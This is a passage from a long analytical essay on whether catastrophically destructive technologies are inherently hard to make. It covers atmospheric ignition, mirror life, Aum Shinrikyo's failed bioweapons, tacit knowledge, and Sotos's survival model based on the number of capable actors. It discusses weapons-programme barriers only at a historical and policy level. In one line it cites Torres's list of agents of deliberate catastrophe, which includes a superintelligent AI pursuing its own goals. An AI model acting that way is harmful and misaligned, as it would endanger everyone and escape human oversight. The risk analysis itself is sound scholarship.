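Nature's record also gives the argument less support than it needs. Nielsen observes that something like "grey goo", the imaginary swarm of self-copying machines that consumes everything around it, has happened on Earth at least twice. One case was the origin of life, and the other was the great oxygenation event, more than two billion years ago, when microbes changed the atmosphere of the whole planet by giving off oxygen, which was poisonous to much of the life that already existed. Someone who had watched the Earth for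 its first two billion years could have wrongly concluded that no microbe could do such a thing, because none had done it yet.

### The planet of magnesium sand

Nielsen imagines a planet of magnesium sand whose inhabitants have never seen a fire and don't know that their world could burn. Carbon dioxide puts out most fires, but burning magnesium can take oxygen from it and keep burning, as school demonstrations show. The inhabitants would have to learn a great deal of chemistry to see the danger, but could then burn their world with almost no effort, so ignorance is their only access barrier.

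A weakness in the example, which Nielsen doesn't discuss, is that the sands might have burned long before anyone evolved to study them. Over billions of years, a meteorite, volcano or lightning strike might have supplied enough heat and oxygen in the same place to ignite them, and the argument from nature would then hold for this planet. Until somebody does the detailed calculations, the example shows that ignorance could be the only barrier to a catastrophe, but not that this is true in many places.

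Nielsen adds that experiments to test the idea would be quite safe on Earth, except for the experimenter. Earth has no magnesium deserts, so a reaction that would destroy a world that had them is only a classroom demonstration here. Nielsen once thought that the existence of cheap, easy and catastrophic technologies depended only on the laws of physics and how far technology had advanced. He now thinks it also depends on accidents of history, such as which germs a population has already been exposed to.

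Sandberg also sees no strong reason why vaccines had to be invented after long sea voyages. He thinks that if vaccines had come first, they would have prevented the epidemics that devastated the Americas. The germs that Europeans carried across the Atlantic had long circulated in the Old World, but the Old World's survival was no evidence that the Americas would be safe from them.

This further limits the argument from nature, because a clean record applies only to the conditions in which nature's trials took place, and people keep changing those conditions. Nielsen allows that some dangers might be almost impossible to defend against in any environment, such as a cheap way to make a large black hole on the Earth's surface, which he considers logically possible but implausible.

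### Could a bomb set fire to the air?

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller suggested that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Air is mostly nitrogen, and nitrogen nuclei release energy when they fuse. If the explosion heated the surrounding air enough to start fusion, and the fusion heated the next layer of air, the reaction might travel around the world. Teller's concern was a real example of the risk Bostrom worries about, that an experiment might unexpectedly destroy the planet.

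The physicists had to work out the answer from theory because, as far as anyone knew, nothing had ever heated dense air on Earth to the temperatures at the centre of a nuclear explosion. Asteroids have hit the Earth with far more energy than any bomb, but they spread that energy through a great mass of rock and air, which gets nowhere near as hot.

A fusion fire could spread through the atmosphere only if fusion added energy to the hot air faster than the air's electrons radiated it away. Teller's colleague Hans Bethe soon concluded that fusion could not do this. Further calculations supported him, showing that the air would lose energy faster than it gained it even on assumptions chosen to make ignition more likely. The Trinity test went ahead in July 1945 and did not ignite the atmosphere.

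The physics was favourable in this case, but the physicists only knew that because they had checked. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller wrote a report on the problem in 1946, and still recommended more work because the argument was complicated and some of the experimental data were missing. Their caution was reasonable, because able people with more data and better computers later made a large mistake on a related problem. In 1954 American weapons designers expected the Castle Bravo hydrogen bomb to yield about 6 megatonnes, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one of the two lithium isotopes in the fuel would contribute very little.

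### Mirror life

Igniting the atmosphere turned out to be impossible, but biologists think mirror life is probably possible, even though it has never arisen in nature.

Many of the molecules in living things come in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed building blocks. A mirror organism would have all of this reversed. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in *Science* that nobody should make one (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024, *Confronting risks of mirror life*). Some of them had held the creation of mirror bacteria as a long-term goal, and the group reports that most of its members were sceptical of the danger at first.

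Mirror life hasn't evolved in 3.5 billion years, but it is a concern now because several laboratories had made creating it a long-term aim, according to *Biological risk from the mirror world*, an online essay about the warning. Adamala and colleagues explain that its absence from nature is no reassurance. Evolution works in small steps, and no series of small steps can reverse the handedness of a complex molecule like DNA, let alone all of an organism's molecules at once. Once it existed, a mirror bacterium could work just as well as the ordinary kind, and a laboratory might be able to make one without going through the intermediate steps that evolution would need.

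The danger of a mirror bacterium comes from how it would interact with other organisms. Immune systems largely recognise invaders by the shape of their molecules, and the viruses that prey on bacteria recognise their hosts in the same way. Adamala and colleagues think that mirror bacteria could escape many of these defences. They couldn't rule out an organism that spread through many ecosystems and caused lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

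A mirror bacterium would be dangerous only because the rest of life has the opposite handedness. In itself it would be no stronger than the ordinary strain it was copied from, so the danger illustrates Nielsen's point about contingent facts. It would also be at a disadvantage, because many of the nutrients around it would have the wrong handedness. Nobody knows how these effects would balance out. There is no mirror organism to test, so the evidence comes from experiments on separate mirror molecules and from general biology, and the authors call their analysis "necessarily uncertain".

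A letter to *Science* had already predicted in 1992 that mirror life would have "built-in immunity to attack from 'normal' life" (quoted in James Smith, *Opening remarks* at a workshop on the subject, 2025). Few people followed this up for three decades.

According to the 2024 warning, the ability to create mirror life was at least a decade away and would require large investments and major technical advances. Later estimates are similar. Two of the same scientists gave a range of 10 to 30 years in a 2025 article for Think Global Health. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life*, published in March 2026, says mirror life is widely expected to be at least a decade away, but warns that progress could make it cheaper and simpler to create, so that more people could try. *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research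 organisation RAND, reports that experts think mirror life could be created within the next few decades.

Scientists have responded unusually early. After a meeting at Asilomar in California in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless future research convincingly shows that it would not pose severe risks. The two scientists in Think Global Health knew of nobody who still had it as a goal, but Kalra and colleagues write that some laboratories have stated such a goal and that some scientists may pursue it despite the risks. Much of the argument since has been about which research to allow, because separate mirror molecules could make useful drugs and cannot reproduce. In September 2025 *Nature* published a commentary on whether research on mirror-image molecular biology should stop, according to *Mirror Life*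 (2025), a blog post from the same week.

Nobody can currently make a mirror bacterium, so the access barrier is as high as it can be. Adamala and colleagues don't expect it to stay that high by itself. They want governments to make sure that anyone who tries to make one will face several steps that are scientifically hard, expensive and slow. They also think that once somebody had made one, even a version designed to survive only in a laboratory, others would find it much easier to make a dangerous one. If so, the first success would remove most of the protection. Kalra and colleagues conclude that prevention has to come before that first success, because containment might be impossible afterwards.

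### Will people build everything that is possible?

Bostrom's technology completion conjecture, as Sandberg reports it, holds that unless scientific and technological development effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. This suggests that difficulty would delay a dangerous technology rather than prevent it. Leonardo da Vinci imagined flight by airscrew, and helicopters arrived a few centuries later. Charles Babbage planned a mechanical calculator in the 1820s, and by 1991 engineers had built most of it. Sandberg notes that the workshops of Babbage's time could probably have made the parts accurately enough, so for most of those 170 years the machine was possible but didn't exist.

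Taken strictly, the conjecture is false, as Sandberg explains. A civilisation has finite time and can reach only a finite part of the universe. The number of possible machines grows exponentially with the number of parts, so even some quite simple machines will never be built. Nielsen agrees that most technologies will never be discovered, however much intelligence goes into the search. He applies to human inventors the same arithmetic he used against the ice-nine argument. Understanding narrows the search enormously but still leaves a very large number of possibilities.

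Sandberg thinks this objection misses the point, because what matters is whether an advanced civilisation could gain any significant capability that it, or even one person or a small group within it, wanted, not whether it would build every possible machine. There are usually many routes to a capability, so a civilisation that misses one may find another. He also thinks people might be able to prevent the conjecture from coming true by agreeing not to pursue certain things, though he found that none of the technology bans he examined was watertight. Even if every important capability eventually arrives, the order can make a difference. He suggests that if space rockets had come before nuclear weapons, humanity might have had settlements beyond the Earth by the time it could fight a nuclear war.

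If the conjecture is even roughly true, difficulty can delay a dangerous technology, but only impossibility can rule it out. Nature's record is strong evidence that high-energy collisions can't cause a catastrophe, because collisions similar to those in a collider happen constantly throughout the universe. It is fairly strong evidence against a catastrophe from any simple change of state in a common substance like water. It is weak evidence when a designer purifies a material, assembles parts that never meet in nature, or skips the intermediate steps that evolution would need. Atomic bombs, mirror bacteria and most of engineering involve at least one of these.

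There seems, then, to be no general rule that the most destructive designed technologies must be the hardest to make. Scientists have to check each one, as the physicists checked the atmosphere, and checking carries its own risk. On the magnesium planet, a chemist who set out to prove that the sands were safe would be the first person to learn how to burn them. Nielsen admits that he would find it intensely interesting to prove that an easy route to a nuclear weapon or a deadly pathogen exists. He suspects that many scientists feel the same pull, and thinks they ought to resist it.

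## Do the skills and resources required screen out those who would cause a catastrophe?

If physics does not guarantee that the most destructive technologies are hard to make, a lot depends on who can make them. Amodei argued that the skills and resources required act as a screen, because people who have them seldom want mass death. Biological weapons are a good test of this idea because the barrier to making them is mostly skill and organisation. Dangerous organisms occur in nature, so there is no equivalent of scarce enriched uranium.

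Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* counts only two known attempts by non-state actors to make and release an airborne biological weapon: one by the cult Aum Shinrikyo in the early 1990s, and the anthrax letters of 2001.

### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum began as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members and some two dozen properties in Japan, as well as offices in the United States, Germany and Russia. Its leader, Shoko Asahara, had long preached that the apocalypse was coming. In 1990 the cult spent millions of dollars on Japan's parliamentary election and won hardly any votes. The defeat seems to have persuaded him to bring the apocalypse about himself.

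The cult spent millions more on unconventional weapons and had educated people to work on them. The head of the biological programme had studied agricultural and veterinary medicine and then virology at doctoral level, and another senior member was a medical doctor. Between 1990 and 1993, the cult released the programme's products several times in and around Tokyo. As far as anyone knows, the releases harmed nobody, and even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed well.

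Aum had more success with chemical weapons. On 20 March 1995 its members released the nerve agent sarin in the Tokyo subway. Thirteen people eventually died and more than 5,500 were injured, according to Zanders in *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists*, though some accounts give slightly lower figures. Chemical weapons harm only the people they reach and do not spread from one victim to the next, so an attack on civilisation would have needed a different kind of weapon.

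Nobody seems to have questioned the cult's leaders in detail about the biological programme until Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, led a study of it. His team interviewed and wrote to former leaders, some of them on death row. *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), which presents the results, concludes that chemical weapons are more accessible to terrorists than biological ones. Danzig explained at the launch that a trained chemist can largely follow a recipe, but "you need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab" (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011).

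Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study, thinks the biological programme probably never obtained a dangerous organism, and that if it had, any of several other independent obstacles could have stopped it. Asahara came to suspect that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to make groups like his waste their time.

Bleek thinks the cult's bungling contributed about as much to its failure as the difficulty of biology did. Its members lost interest in projects quickly, and they were distracted by plasma guns, giant mirrors in space and Nikola Tesla's writings on earthquake machines. When their own tests showed that a product had no effect, they released it anyway. A more patient group with the same money might have got further.

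The police did not stop the programme either. They knew nothing about the weapons, but when they arrested three of the cult's leaders in 1990 over a fraudulent land purchase, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its weapons facilities. When neighbours complained in 1993 about a foul smell from one of the cult's buildings, officers collected samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack.

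### Tacit knowledge

The Soviet Union had none of Aum's handicaps. It could recruit good scientists and had no police to hide from. It signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which by common estimates employed tens of thousands of people. The rest of the world knew very little about the programme until one of its scientists defected to Britain in 1989, according to a book review for the Arms Control Association.

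The work still went slowly. Staff at one plant in Kazakhstan needed several years to make a weapon that another Soviet site had already developed, even with written instructions and help from colleagues who came from older sites. NCEEER's *Analyzing knowledge production in Soviet bioweapons development*, a case study of a former plant there, concludes that such a weapon is "not merely reducible to money, recipes, equipment, and infrastructure". It also depends on skills that weapons scientists built up over years of work and that outsiders cannot easily get.

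These skills are tacit knowledge. An experienced experimenter often can't say exactly what she does differently from a beginner, so she can't put it in the instructions. In *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?* (2015), the infectious-disease doctor Amesh Adalja credits the scholar Kathleen Vogel with identifying how important tacit knowledge is for biological weapons. If Vogel is right, a published paper reveals much less than it seems to, and the Livermore designer James Frank's doubts about stolen bomb blueprints apply to biology too.

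In *Barriers to bioweapons* (2012), the political scientist Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that skilled people are not enough either. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley examined past programmes, including the American and Soviet ones, and found that some had gathered the information and the experts but still did poorly. Success depended on whether the experts could work together, because people at each stage of a large project have to learn from people at the others. That depends on management, how the organisation divides up the work, and whether colleagues trust each other. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley found the same constraints in small programmes, such as those of South Africa and Aum.

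Secrecy makes all of this worse, because people who aren't allowed to talk to each other can't teach each other. The blogger eukaryote, reviewing her later book on the subject, adds that senior managers of a secret programme have to take more on trust, which makes it easier for subordinates to steal from the programme. An illegal group faces these problems in full, since one conversation with the wrong person could end its project. Fear of the police can therefore slow a group down even when the police don't know it exists.

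eukaryote, who did not check the history independently, finds the book persuasive and agrees that none of its five programmes produced much of military value for the money. But the officers who judged those programmes wanted reliable weapons that they could control, and a programme can fail by that standard and still be very dangerous. In 1979 an accidental release of anthrax from a military plant in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk killed at least 66 people. The Soviet Union also did eventually make biological weapons in quantity. Its history is good evidence that such work takes a long time even with a state's resources, but weak evidence that a determined state will fail.

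### Skills for sale

Skills that are tacit today may not stay tacit. The first sequence of the human genome took an international project 13 years and roughly $3 billion. A customer can now send a sample to a company and get a genome back within weeks for less than the price of a laptop. Sequencing still takes skill, but the company's staff and machines provide it, so the customer doesn't need it.

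Some writers expected much of biology to become easier for amateurs. *Synthetic Biology and Biosecurity*, which treats the supposed threat from amateur biologists as a myth, quotes several of them. In 2003 Carlson wrote that the home molecular laboratory was "not far off". In 2008 Schmidt imagined people of average intelligence creating new organisms in their garages. Jonathan Tucker, an expert on chemical and biological weapons, predicted that companies would turn the tools of synthetic biology into kits that amateurs could get more easily.

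The record so far supports the sceptics. According to Adalja, an American commission on weapons of mass destruction predicted in 2008 that terrorists would attack by 2013, most likely with a biological weapon. No such mass-casualty attack happened. *A review of the question of WMD terrorism* (2019) notes that several senior American figures had already predicted one within five or ten years after Aum.

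A prediction that is slow to come true isn't necessarily wrong, and tacit knowledge can still matter when kits are available. Companies package one technique at a time, starting with those that many customers want. A kit can make a single step easy, but people still have to choose the steps, join them up and notice when something has gone wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley thinks programmes do this work badly. The need for these skills would protect us for longer than the difficulty of any single technique, though Richard Moulange, in *AI designs genomes from scratch & outperforms virologists at lab work*, thinks AI is already starting to supply them.

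### Do capable people have more to lose?

Skill alone would not be much of a screen if capable people were as likely as anyone else to want a catastrophe. Amodei argues that they are less likely to, partly because years of training tend to weed out people who are impulsive or can't work with others. Those who finish have a career, and usually friends and colleagues who would notice if something was wrong.

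The need for collaborators is probably a stronger restraint. Suppose a plot needs five specialists, one specialist in a hundred would join if asked, and one in ten of those who refuse would tell the police. The organiser would have to approach about 500 people, and about 50 of them would report him. These numbers are invented, but openly recruiting experts for mass murder looks hopeless under almost any plausible assumptions.

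Aum avoided this problem by recruiting people, who joined for spiritual reasons, and involving them in crime later. In 1988 a follower drowned by accident during a ritual, and the leaders had the body secretly burned. The next year members killed a friend of his who wanted to leave the cult, and then a lawyer who represented members' families, along with the lawyer's wife and baby son. Bleek thinks each crime weakened the inhibitions of the inner circle and made it harder to leave, because they were all now criminals. About a dozen people carried out the attacks. Many of the others who worked in the weapons plants probably didn't know what they were helping make.

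States can recruit scientists to build catastrophic weapons even more easily. A Soviet biological weapons scientist's salary, promotion and standing among his colleagues all depended on doing his job well. Careers and social ties restrain a scientist only while the people around him disapprove of the weapon, and they push him towards building it when his employer wants it.

Education is not a reliable guide to motive either. *Agential Risks* (Torres, 2016) cites research that found that well-educated, technologically literate men were the largest group of members in the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement that the FBI has linked to domestic terrorism. Few of these men would want to end civilisation, but the finding is some evidence against the idea that technical education and extremism rarely go together.

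Extreme beliefs may also make people less competent. Aum's leaders chose their scientists from among believers, who probably would not have told Asahara that his plan for the apocalypse was technically unsound. This might explain why the cult kept using products that its own tests had shown to be harmless. If so, competent people are less likely to attempt a catastrophe partly because extreme beliefs impair judgement, and not only because competent people have careers to lose. But one case cannot establish that, and scientists in the Soviet programme judged technical questions well enough while working towards a terrible end.

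If long training screens out people who would cause a catastrophe, it could stop doing so once someone can buy the ability or get it from a machine. That person would no longer have to spend ten years in laboratories among colleagues who might notice him.

### The 2001 letters

In September and October 2001, somebody posted anthrax to American news organisations and two senators. Five people died and 17 fell ill. Investigators first focused on Steven Hatfill, a scientist who had worked at the US Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland. He sued, and the government paid him millions of dollars to settle. Investigators then turned to Bruce Ivins, who had worked on anthrax vaccines at the same laboratory for decades. Ivins killed himself in July 2008, while prosecutors were preparing charges. In 2010 the Justice Department closed the case, concluding that he had acted alone.

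Several of his colleagues did not believe it, and no court tested the evidence. In 2011 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax had come from. The department said its case also rested on other evidence, such as Ivins's late hours in the laboratory. If the department was wrong, the sender was probably still somebody with specialised skills or access, because very few people could have made the anthrax in the letters.

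If prosecutors were right that Bruce Ivins carried out the 2001 anthrax attacks, he is a serious counterexample to the idea that a scientist's career keeps him harmless. He had a doctorate, a security clearance, a family and a steady job, and in 2003 he received a high civilian award for his work. Prosecutors suggested that his career gave him the motive, because he feared losing his vaccine programme and thought an attack would revive interest in it.

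But whoever sent the letters does not seem to have wanted mass death. The sender advised readers of some letters to take penicillin, and stated in later ones that they contained anthrax. Skilled people who are willing to kill some people are rare, and those who want to kill everybody must be much rarer. The letters therefore show that the skills and resources required can fail to prevent murder, but not that they would fail to prevent a catastrophe.

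Scientists disagree about how much weight to give such a case. *Addressing the Misuse Potential of Life Science Research* describes a Swiss project in which most of the participating researchers rated the risk of misuse as very low. Some pointed out that many of the tools had existed for years and that the letters were still the only large-scale misuse of research. Audrey Kurth Cronin argued in the terrorism journal CTC Sentinel in 2022 that the most significant new biological risks come largely from knowledgeable insiders, groups acting for hostile states and irresponsible experimenters. Both views could be right, because misuse could be very unlikely overall and still come mostly from insiders.

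### Who would press the button?

To examine motive, the philosopher Émile Torres imagines a world in which every citizen has access to a "doomsday button" and asks who would press it. With the access barrier removed, those who would press it are the people who are now stopped only by difficulty.

Torres names five kinds of agent that might cause an existential catastrophe on purpose:

- a superintelligent AI with goals of its own;
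- "idiosyncratic actors", people with a private grudge, such as the two teenagers who attacked Columbine High School in 1999;
- ecoterrorists who think nature would be better off without humans or without industrial civilisation;
- religious terrorists, above all those who believe that the world must end;
- rogue states.

Wanting extinction is rarer than this list may suggest. Anyone who deliberately causes it must want everyone else to die and be indifferent to their own survival. That rules out most states and political terrorists, who want to change the world and then live in it. Even among apocalyptic groups, Torres found no notable one that met both conditions. Some, such as Aum, wanted to destroy the wicked and survive, while others, such as the Heaven's Gate cult, wanted only their own deaths. Torres doesn't think this makes such a group unlikely in future, and expects environmental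 damage to drive more people towards apocalyptic beliefs.

Torres thinks the Columbine killers would have pressed a doomsday button. That may be true, but pressing a button takes a second, while causing a real catastrophe might take ten years of work. Many people feel murderous for a while, but few stay that way through years of failed experiments. The Columbine attack also shows that skill can matter a lot even in a small attack. The killers had turned propane tanks into bombs that could have killed all 488 students in the cafeteria, but the bombs didn't explode, and the killers shot 13 people dead instead.

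Torres's later paper, *Maniacs, Misanthropes, and Omnicidal Terrorists* (2023), sorts agents by four aims: killing a large part of humanity, destroying civilisation, setting off global violence or an apocalyptic war, and causing extinction. This is more useful for judging whether the required skills and resources screen people out, because the aims need very different abilities. Aum, for example, expected a third world war. A group that wants such a war might try to provoke one between states that already have the weapons, so it would not need to build weapons on that scale itself. It would still need to deceive or panic a government, which is hard, but it would not need a virologist's skills.

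States are the clearest exception to Amodei's idea that ability tends to come with restraint. They have the money and the specialists, and although few could want extinction, many have had reasons to prepare to kill on an enormous scale. The Soviet leaders wanted biological weapons for a possible war, just as they and the Americans wanted nuclear ones. A government can end up fighting a war that it planned for but hoped never to fight. Torres also discusses Luke Kemp's idea of "agents of doom", the relatively few powerful organisations, including militaries and large companies, that create most of the danger. They can do so without wanting a catastrophe.

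Screening people by motive does not prevent accidents. Torres thinks far more people could cause a catastrophe by mistake than would cause one on purpose, and points out that professionals make mistakes too. Staff at a US government laboratory once accidentally contaminated a fairly mild flu sample with a dangerous bird flu strain. In *Who would destroy the world?* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2016), Torres argues that error could become a greater threat than terror if such technologies became widely accessible. Skill helps by making people more careful, but the staff at Sverdlovsk were skilled and still had an accident.

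### Counting the steps

Weak actors outnumber powerful ones, so it isn't obvious which group is more dangerous. Sandberg and Nelson (2020) compare them using a simple mathematical model in *Who Should We Fear More*. They treat an attack or accident as a chain of steps from intention to release, and an actor has to succeed at every one. They assume that power follows a power law, so actors become much rarer as power increases. In the model, the chance of passing a step follows an S-shaped curve that is near zero for very weak actors, climbs steeply, and levels off near one for very strong actors.

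If an actor's chance of success at each step is p and there are N independent steps, the chance of completing them all is p^N. This chance falls much faster for weak actors than for strong ones as steps are added. Suppose, with invented figures, that a million weak actors each have a 10 per cent chance at every step, ten strong actors each have a 90 per cent chance, and all of them try once. The table gives the expected number of successes in each group.

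| Steps | Weak actors | Strong actors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 3.5 |
| 6 | 1 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 10 | 5.9 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 7.3 |

The culprit would almost certainly be one of the ten strong actors if there were ten steps, but more likely one of the million weak ones if there were five. *Who Should We Fear More* likewise reports that when an event needs many steps, the most likely culprit is powerful, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. It also reports that weaker actors can quickly become the more likely culprits as the number of steps falls. A kit that removes one step can therefore matter much more than it seems to.

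The example gives every actor the same motive, which is unrealistic. If only one strong actor in a hundred would try, the strong actors' figure in the ten-step case falls to 0.035, still 350 times the weak actors' figure. In the six-step case, it falls to about 0.05, and weak actors become a much greater danger than strong ones. Restraint among strong actors therefore lowers the total risk most when the chain is long, because hardly anyone else could succeed.

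When the steps differ in difficulty, Sandberg and Nelson find that the hardest one is the main limit on success. Suppose that one step in the five-step case is so hard that a weak actor has only a one in a million chance of completing it. The expected number of successes among weak actors falls from 10 to 0.0001. If kits made the other four steps certain, that number would rise only to 1, compared with 100,000 if the fifth step had stayed at 10 per cent. Any protection would then depend on keeping that step hard.

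Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that one step in making a new biological agent that could cause a global catastrophe is vastly harder than all the others. He thinks neither modern biotechnology nor AI makes this step easier, so only a well-resourced programme that intended harm could succeed. If he is right, governments should put less effort into controlling what large numbers of biologists can buy, and more into finding the few large programmes. But he acknowledges that his argument is theoretical, and he estimated, but did not measure, that the step is tens of thousands to tens of millions of times harder than the earlier ones. It would be risky to remove other barriers based on that estimate.

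### Who gets through

The skills and resources required seem to screen out untrained people working alone or in small groups, who make up most of those who would press Torres's button. They fail at the first few steps, or give up. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes the rarity of bioterrorism mostly to limits of technology, on the view that many people would be motivated to cause a catastrophe if they could. This view is hard to verify, because people seldom try what they know they can't do. If it is right, these people are harmless only as long as the steps stay hard.

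Rich, organised groups find catastrophic technologies harder to make than their money would suggest. Aum Shinrikyo had thousands of followers and went years without police interference, yet its biological weapons programme failed. It would be unwise to assume that the next such group will be as careless. A trained insider who joined one would bring some of the skill it lacked, but would still have to set up a working laboratory inside a cult.

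Insiders acting alone already have much of the skill, so our main protection is that so few of them want mass death. States have both the skill and the organisation, and the restraint on them is political. Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, who wrote the risk-chain paper with Sandberg, complain that a preoccupation with the "lone wolf virus terrorist" has left threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Mauroni quotes them in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*.

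## How few capable people are few enough, and is their number growing?

Civilisation may not be safe even if very few people can cause a catastrophe and hardly any of them want to, because a tiny yearly risk per person adds up over enough people and years. In *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, the physician John Sotos (2018) calculated how fast this happens. He wanted to know why we have never heard from civilisations on other planets, and suspected that they might not last long after mastering biotechnology. His model is just as useful for estimating how many capable people our own civilisation could survive.

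### A model with two numbers

Sotos uses E for the number of people, groups or states that control a means of ending civilisation, and P for each one's yearly probability of using it for any reason, including mental illness and incompetence. He assumes that they act independently, that E and P stay constant, and that the first use always succeeds.

The chance that one of them does nothing in a given year is 1 − P, so the chance that all E of them do nothing for y years is (1 − P)^(Ey), which is very nearly e^(−EPy) when P is small. The hazard rate, meaning the yearly probability of a catastrophe if none has happened yet, is therefore about EP. Civilisation has an even chance of surviving for ln 2/(EP) years, or about 0.7/(EP). The average survival time is somewhat longer, but at most 1/(EP).

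Suppose P is one in ten million. The table shows what follows for different numbers of capable people.

| Capable people (E) | Risk per year | Median survival | Time until the total risk reaches 1 per cent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 6,900 years | 100 years |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 690 years | 10 years |
| 180,000 | 1.8% | 39 years | 7 months |
| 1,000,000 | about 10% | 7 years | 5 weeks |

The last column matters because few people would accept an even chance of survival. Sotos suggests that governments plan around the time until the risk reaches 1 or 5 per cent, which also leaves some room for a sudden rise in E or P.

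One in ten million a year is a guess, but a reasonable one. Over a 40-year career it comes to four people in a million, and Bostrom thought that more than one in a million might be willing to destroy civilisation. If trained people are less inclined to mass murder than others, as Amodei argues, P could be much lower. With P at one in a billion, the median wait would be about 690 years even with a million capable people.

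### How many people might count

Sotos puts E at about 2 today, for the leaders of the United States and Russia. Many people could find out how nuclear weapons work, but hardly anyone controls enough of them to end civilisation. With E at 2, civilisation has at least an even chance of lasting 1,000 years only if P is no higher than 0.00035, about one in 2,900 a year for each leader. That is far higher than one in ten million, but leaders with arsenals on alert face crises and false alarms that a biologist does not.

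Sotos worries that biotechnology will make E much larger. To estimate the increase, he searched PubMed, a database of medical and biological research, for articles published from 2008 to 2015 and indexed under "genetic techniques". After he removed letters, news and similar items, 585,004 articles remained, with about 1.56 million different author names. About 180,000 of those names appeared on five or more articles. He treats this as a maximum, since some authors publish under more than one name.

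Sotos uses the figure of 180,000 to estimate how many people could exploit a dangerous genetic technique if somebody discovered one. He does not claim that they could end civilisation now, and he says that far fewer people engineer organisms. With E at 180,000, the median survival time is 39 years if P is one in ten million and 390 years if it is one in a hundred million. Both times fall within his overall result of decades to centuries, which is based on values of P that he regards as optimistic.

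The count of authors is the weakest part of the estimate. A statistician who analyses other people's data can easily appear on five genetics papers. But Sotos defines E to include only people with the "full stack", who can make or obtain the weapon and also deliver it on the necessary scale. The history of biological weapons suggests that this takes an organisation. If it took a team of 20, 180,000 authors could form only 9,000 separate teams, and every member of a team would have to agree to the plan.

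Sotos also imagines a future in which hospitals routinely engineer viruses to treat cancer. If the whole world had as many hospitals per head as the European Union, there would be about 200,000, with perhaps a million people doing this work. If each of those people could end civilisation, P would have to be below one in a billion to keep the total risk over ten years below 1 per cent. He doubts that human nature allows this.

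### Where the model is weak

The assumption of independence already fails for the two leaders, since one might launch because the other had launched, or seemed to have. It could fail for biologists too. Bostrom expects that once one person had destroyed a city with an easily made bomb, the idea would occur to many more. But a million hospital workers would share rules and supervisors, and a good rule could reduce the risk from all of them at once.

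P also varies from person to person. Most scientists would never use such a weapon, but someone who learned the skill in order to end civilisation would use it as soon as possible. Sotos points out that P is 1 for such a person, and in the model civilisation then ends immediately. EP may be better understood as the rate at which capable people who would use such a weapon appear. If P is one in ten million per year, a population of 10,000 capable people would produce one such person about every thousand years.

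Sotos says that if P varies around the same average, civilisation will survive for less time than his figures suggest. This is true if P differs from person to person, although the effect is slight unless somebody's P is close to 1, but it is false if everybody has the same P and we don't know what it is. Suppose E is 10,000, and P is equally likely to be one in a billion or one in five million. The average is still about one in ten million, but the chance of surviving 1,000 years is 56 per cent, compared with 37 per cent if P is known to be one in ten million, because civilisation will almost certainly last that long if the lower figure is correct. Not knowing P is therefore a reason to be less sure of disaster as well as less sure of safety.

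In the model, every attempt succeeds. If only one in a hundred did, the hazard rate would be a hundredth of EP, and a million capable people would give a median of 690 years instead of 7. Somebody would still make an attempt about every ten years, so governments would have dozens of warnings before an attempt succeeded, and would surely act on them. Sotos deliberately ignores the effect of near misses to keep the model simple.

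In the model, better defence lowers E. Someone whose weapon others can reliably stop does not have a means of ending civilisation, so a good enough defence would reduce E to zero. Sotos doubts that E would stay at zero, because each new kind of attack might need a new defence. If he is wrong, his survival times are far too short.

The model does show that a low P is little reassurance unless E is also limited. Anyone content for a million people to have such a weapon has to believe either that fewer than one in a billion would use it each year or that nearly every attempt would fail.

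### Easier or more destructive

Sotos's figures apply to a weapon that can end civilisation in one use. A less destructive weapon would have to be available to many more people to pose the same danger, as Bostrom's comparison of a small bomb with a deadly pathogen suggests.

Suppose, for illustration, that a hydrogen bomb exploded in a large city kills a million people. It would take about 1,200 such explosions to reach Bostrom's threshold of 15 per cent of humanity by deaths alone. If P is again one in ten million a year, we would expect that many explosions in ten years only if about 1.2 billion people could make such a bomb. If a single release of a pathogen could kill billions, a million capable people would be enough for us to expect one such release in ten years.

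A barrier that a million people could get past would therefore protect civilisation from the bomb but be much too low for the pathogen. The world would lose about one city to the bomb every ten years, which would be horrible, but civilisation could survive it. Fewer than 1,200 bombs might be enough, because the world economy could collapse long before 15 per cent of humanity was dead. Copycats would also raise P after the first explosion.

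Bostrom's argument that somebody would use a bomb that was easy to make rests on the law of large numbers. He assumes that any randomly chosen person has a small but appreciable chance of wanting to use one, whether from ideology, revenge, delusion or curiosity. In a large enough population, even very rare motives are almost certain to appear. But the argument also needs many of those people to be able to act. It is strong when anyone with a battery can destroy a city, and much weaker when only a few thousand specialists could do it.

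The number of capable people, E, therefore depends on the level of destruction, and it can rise for one level while staying at zero for another. For example, more people than ever may be able to kill a hundred others, while nobody outside a few governments can kill a billion.

### The "law of mad science"

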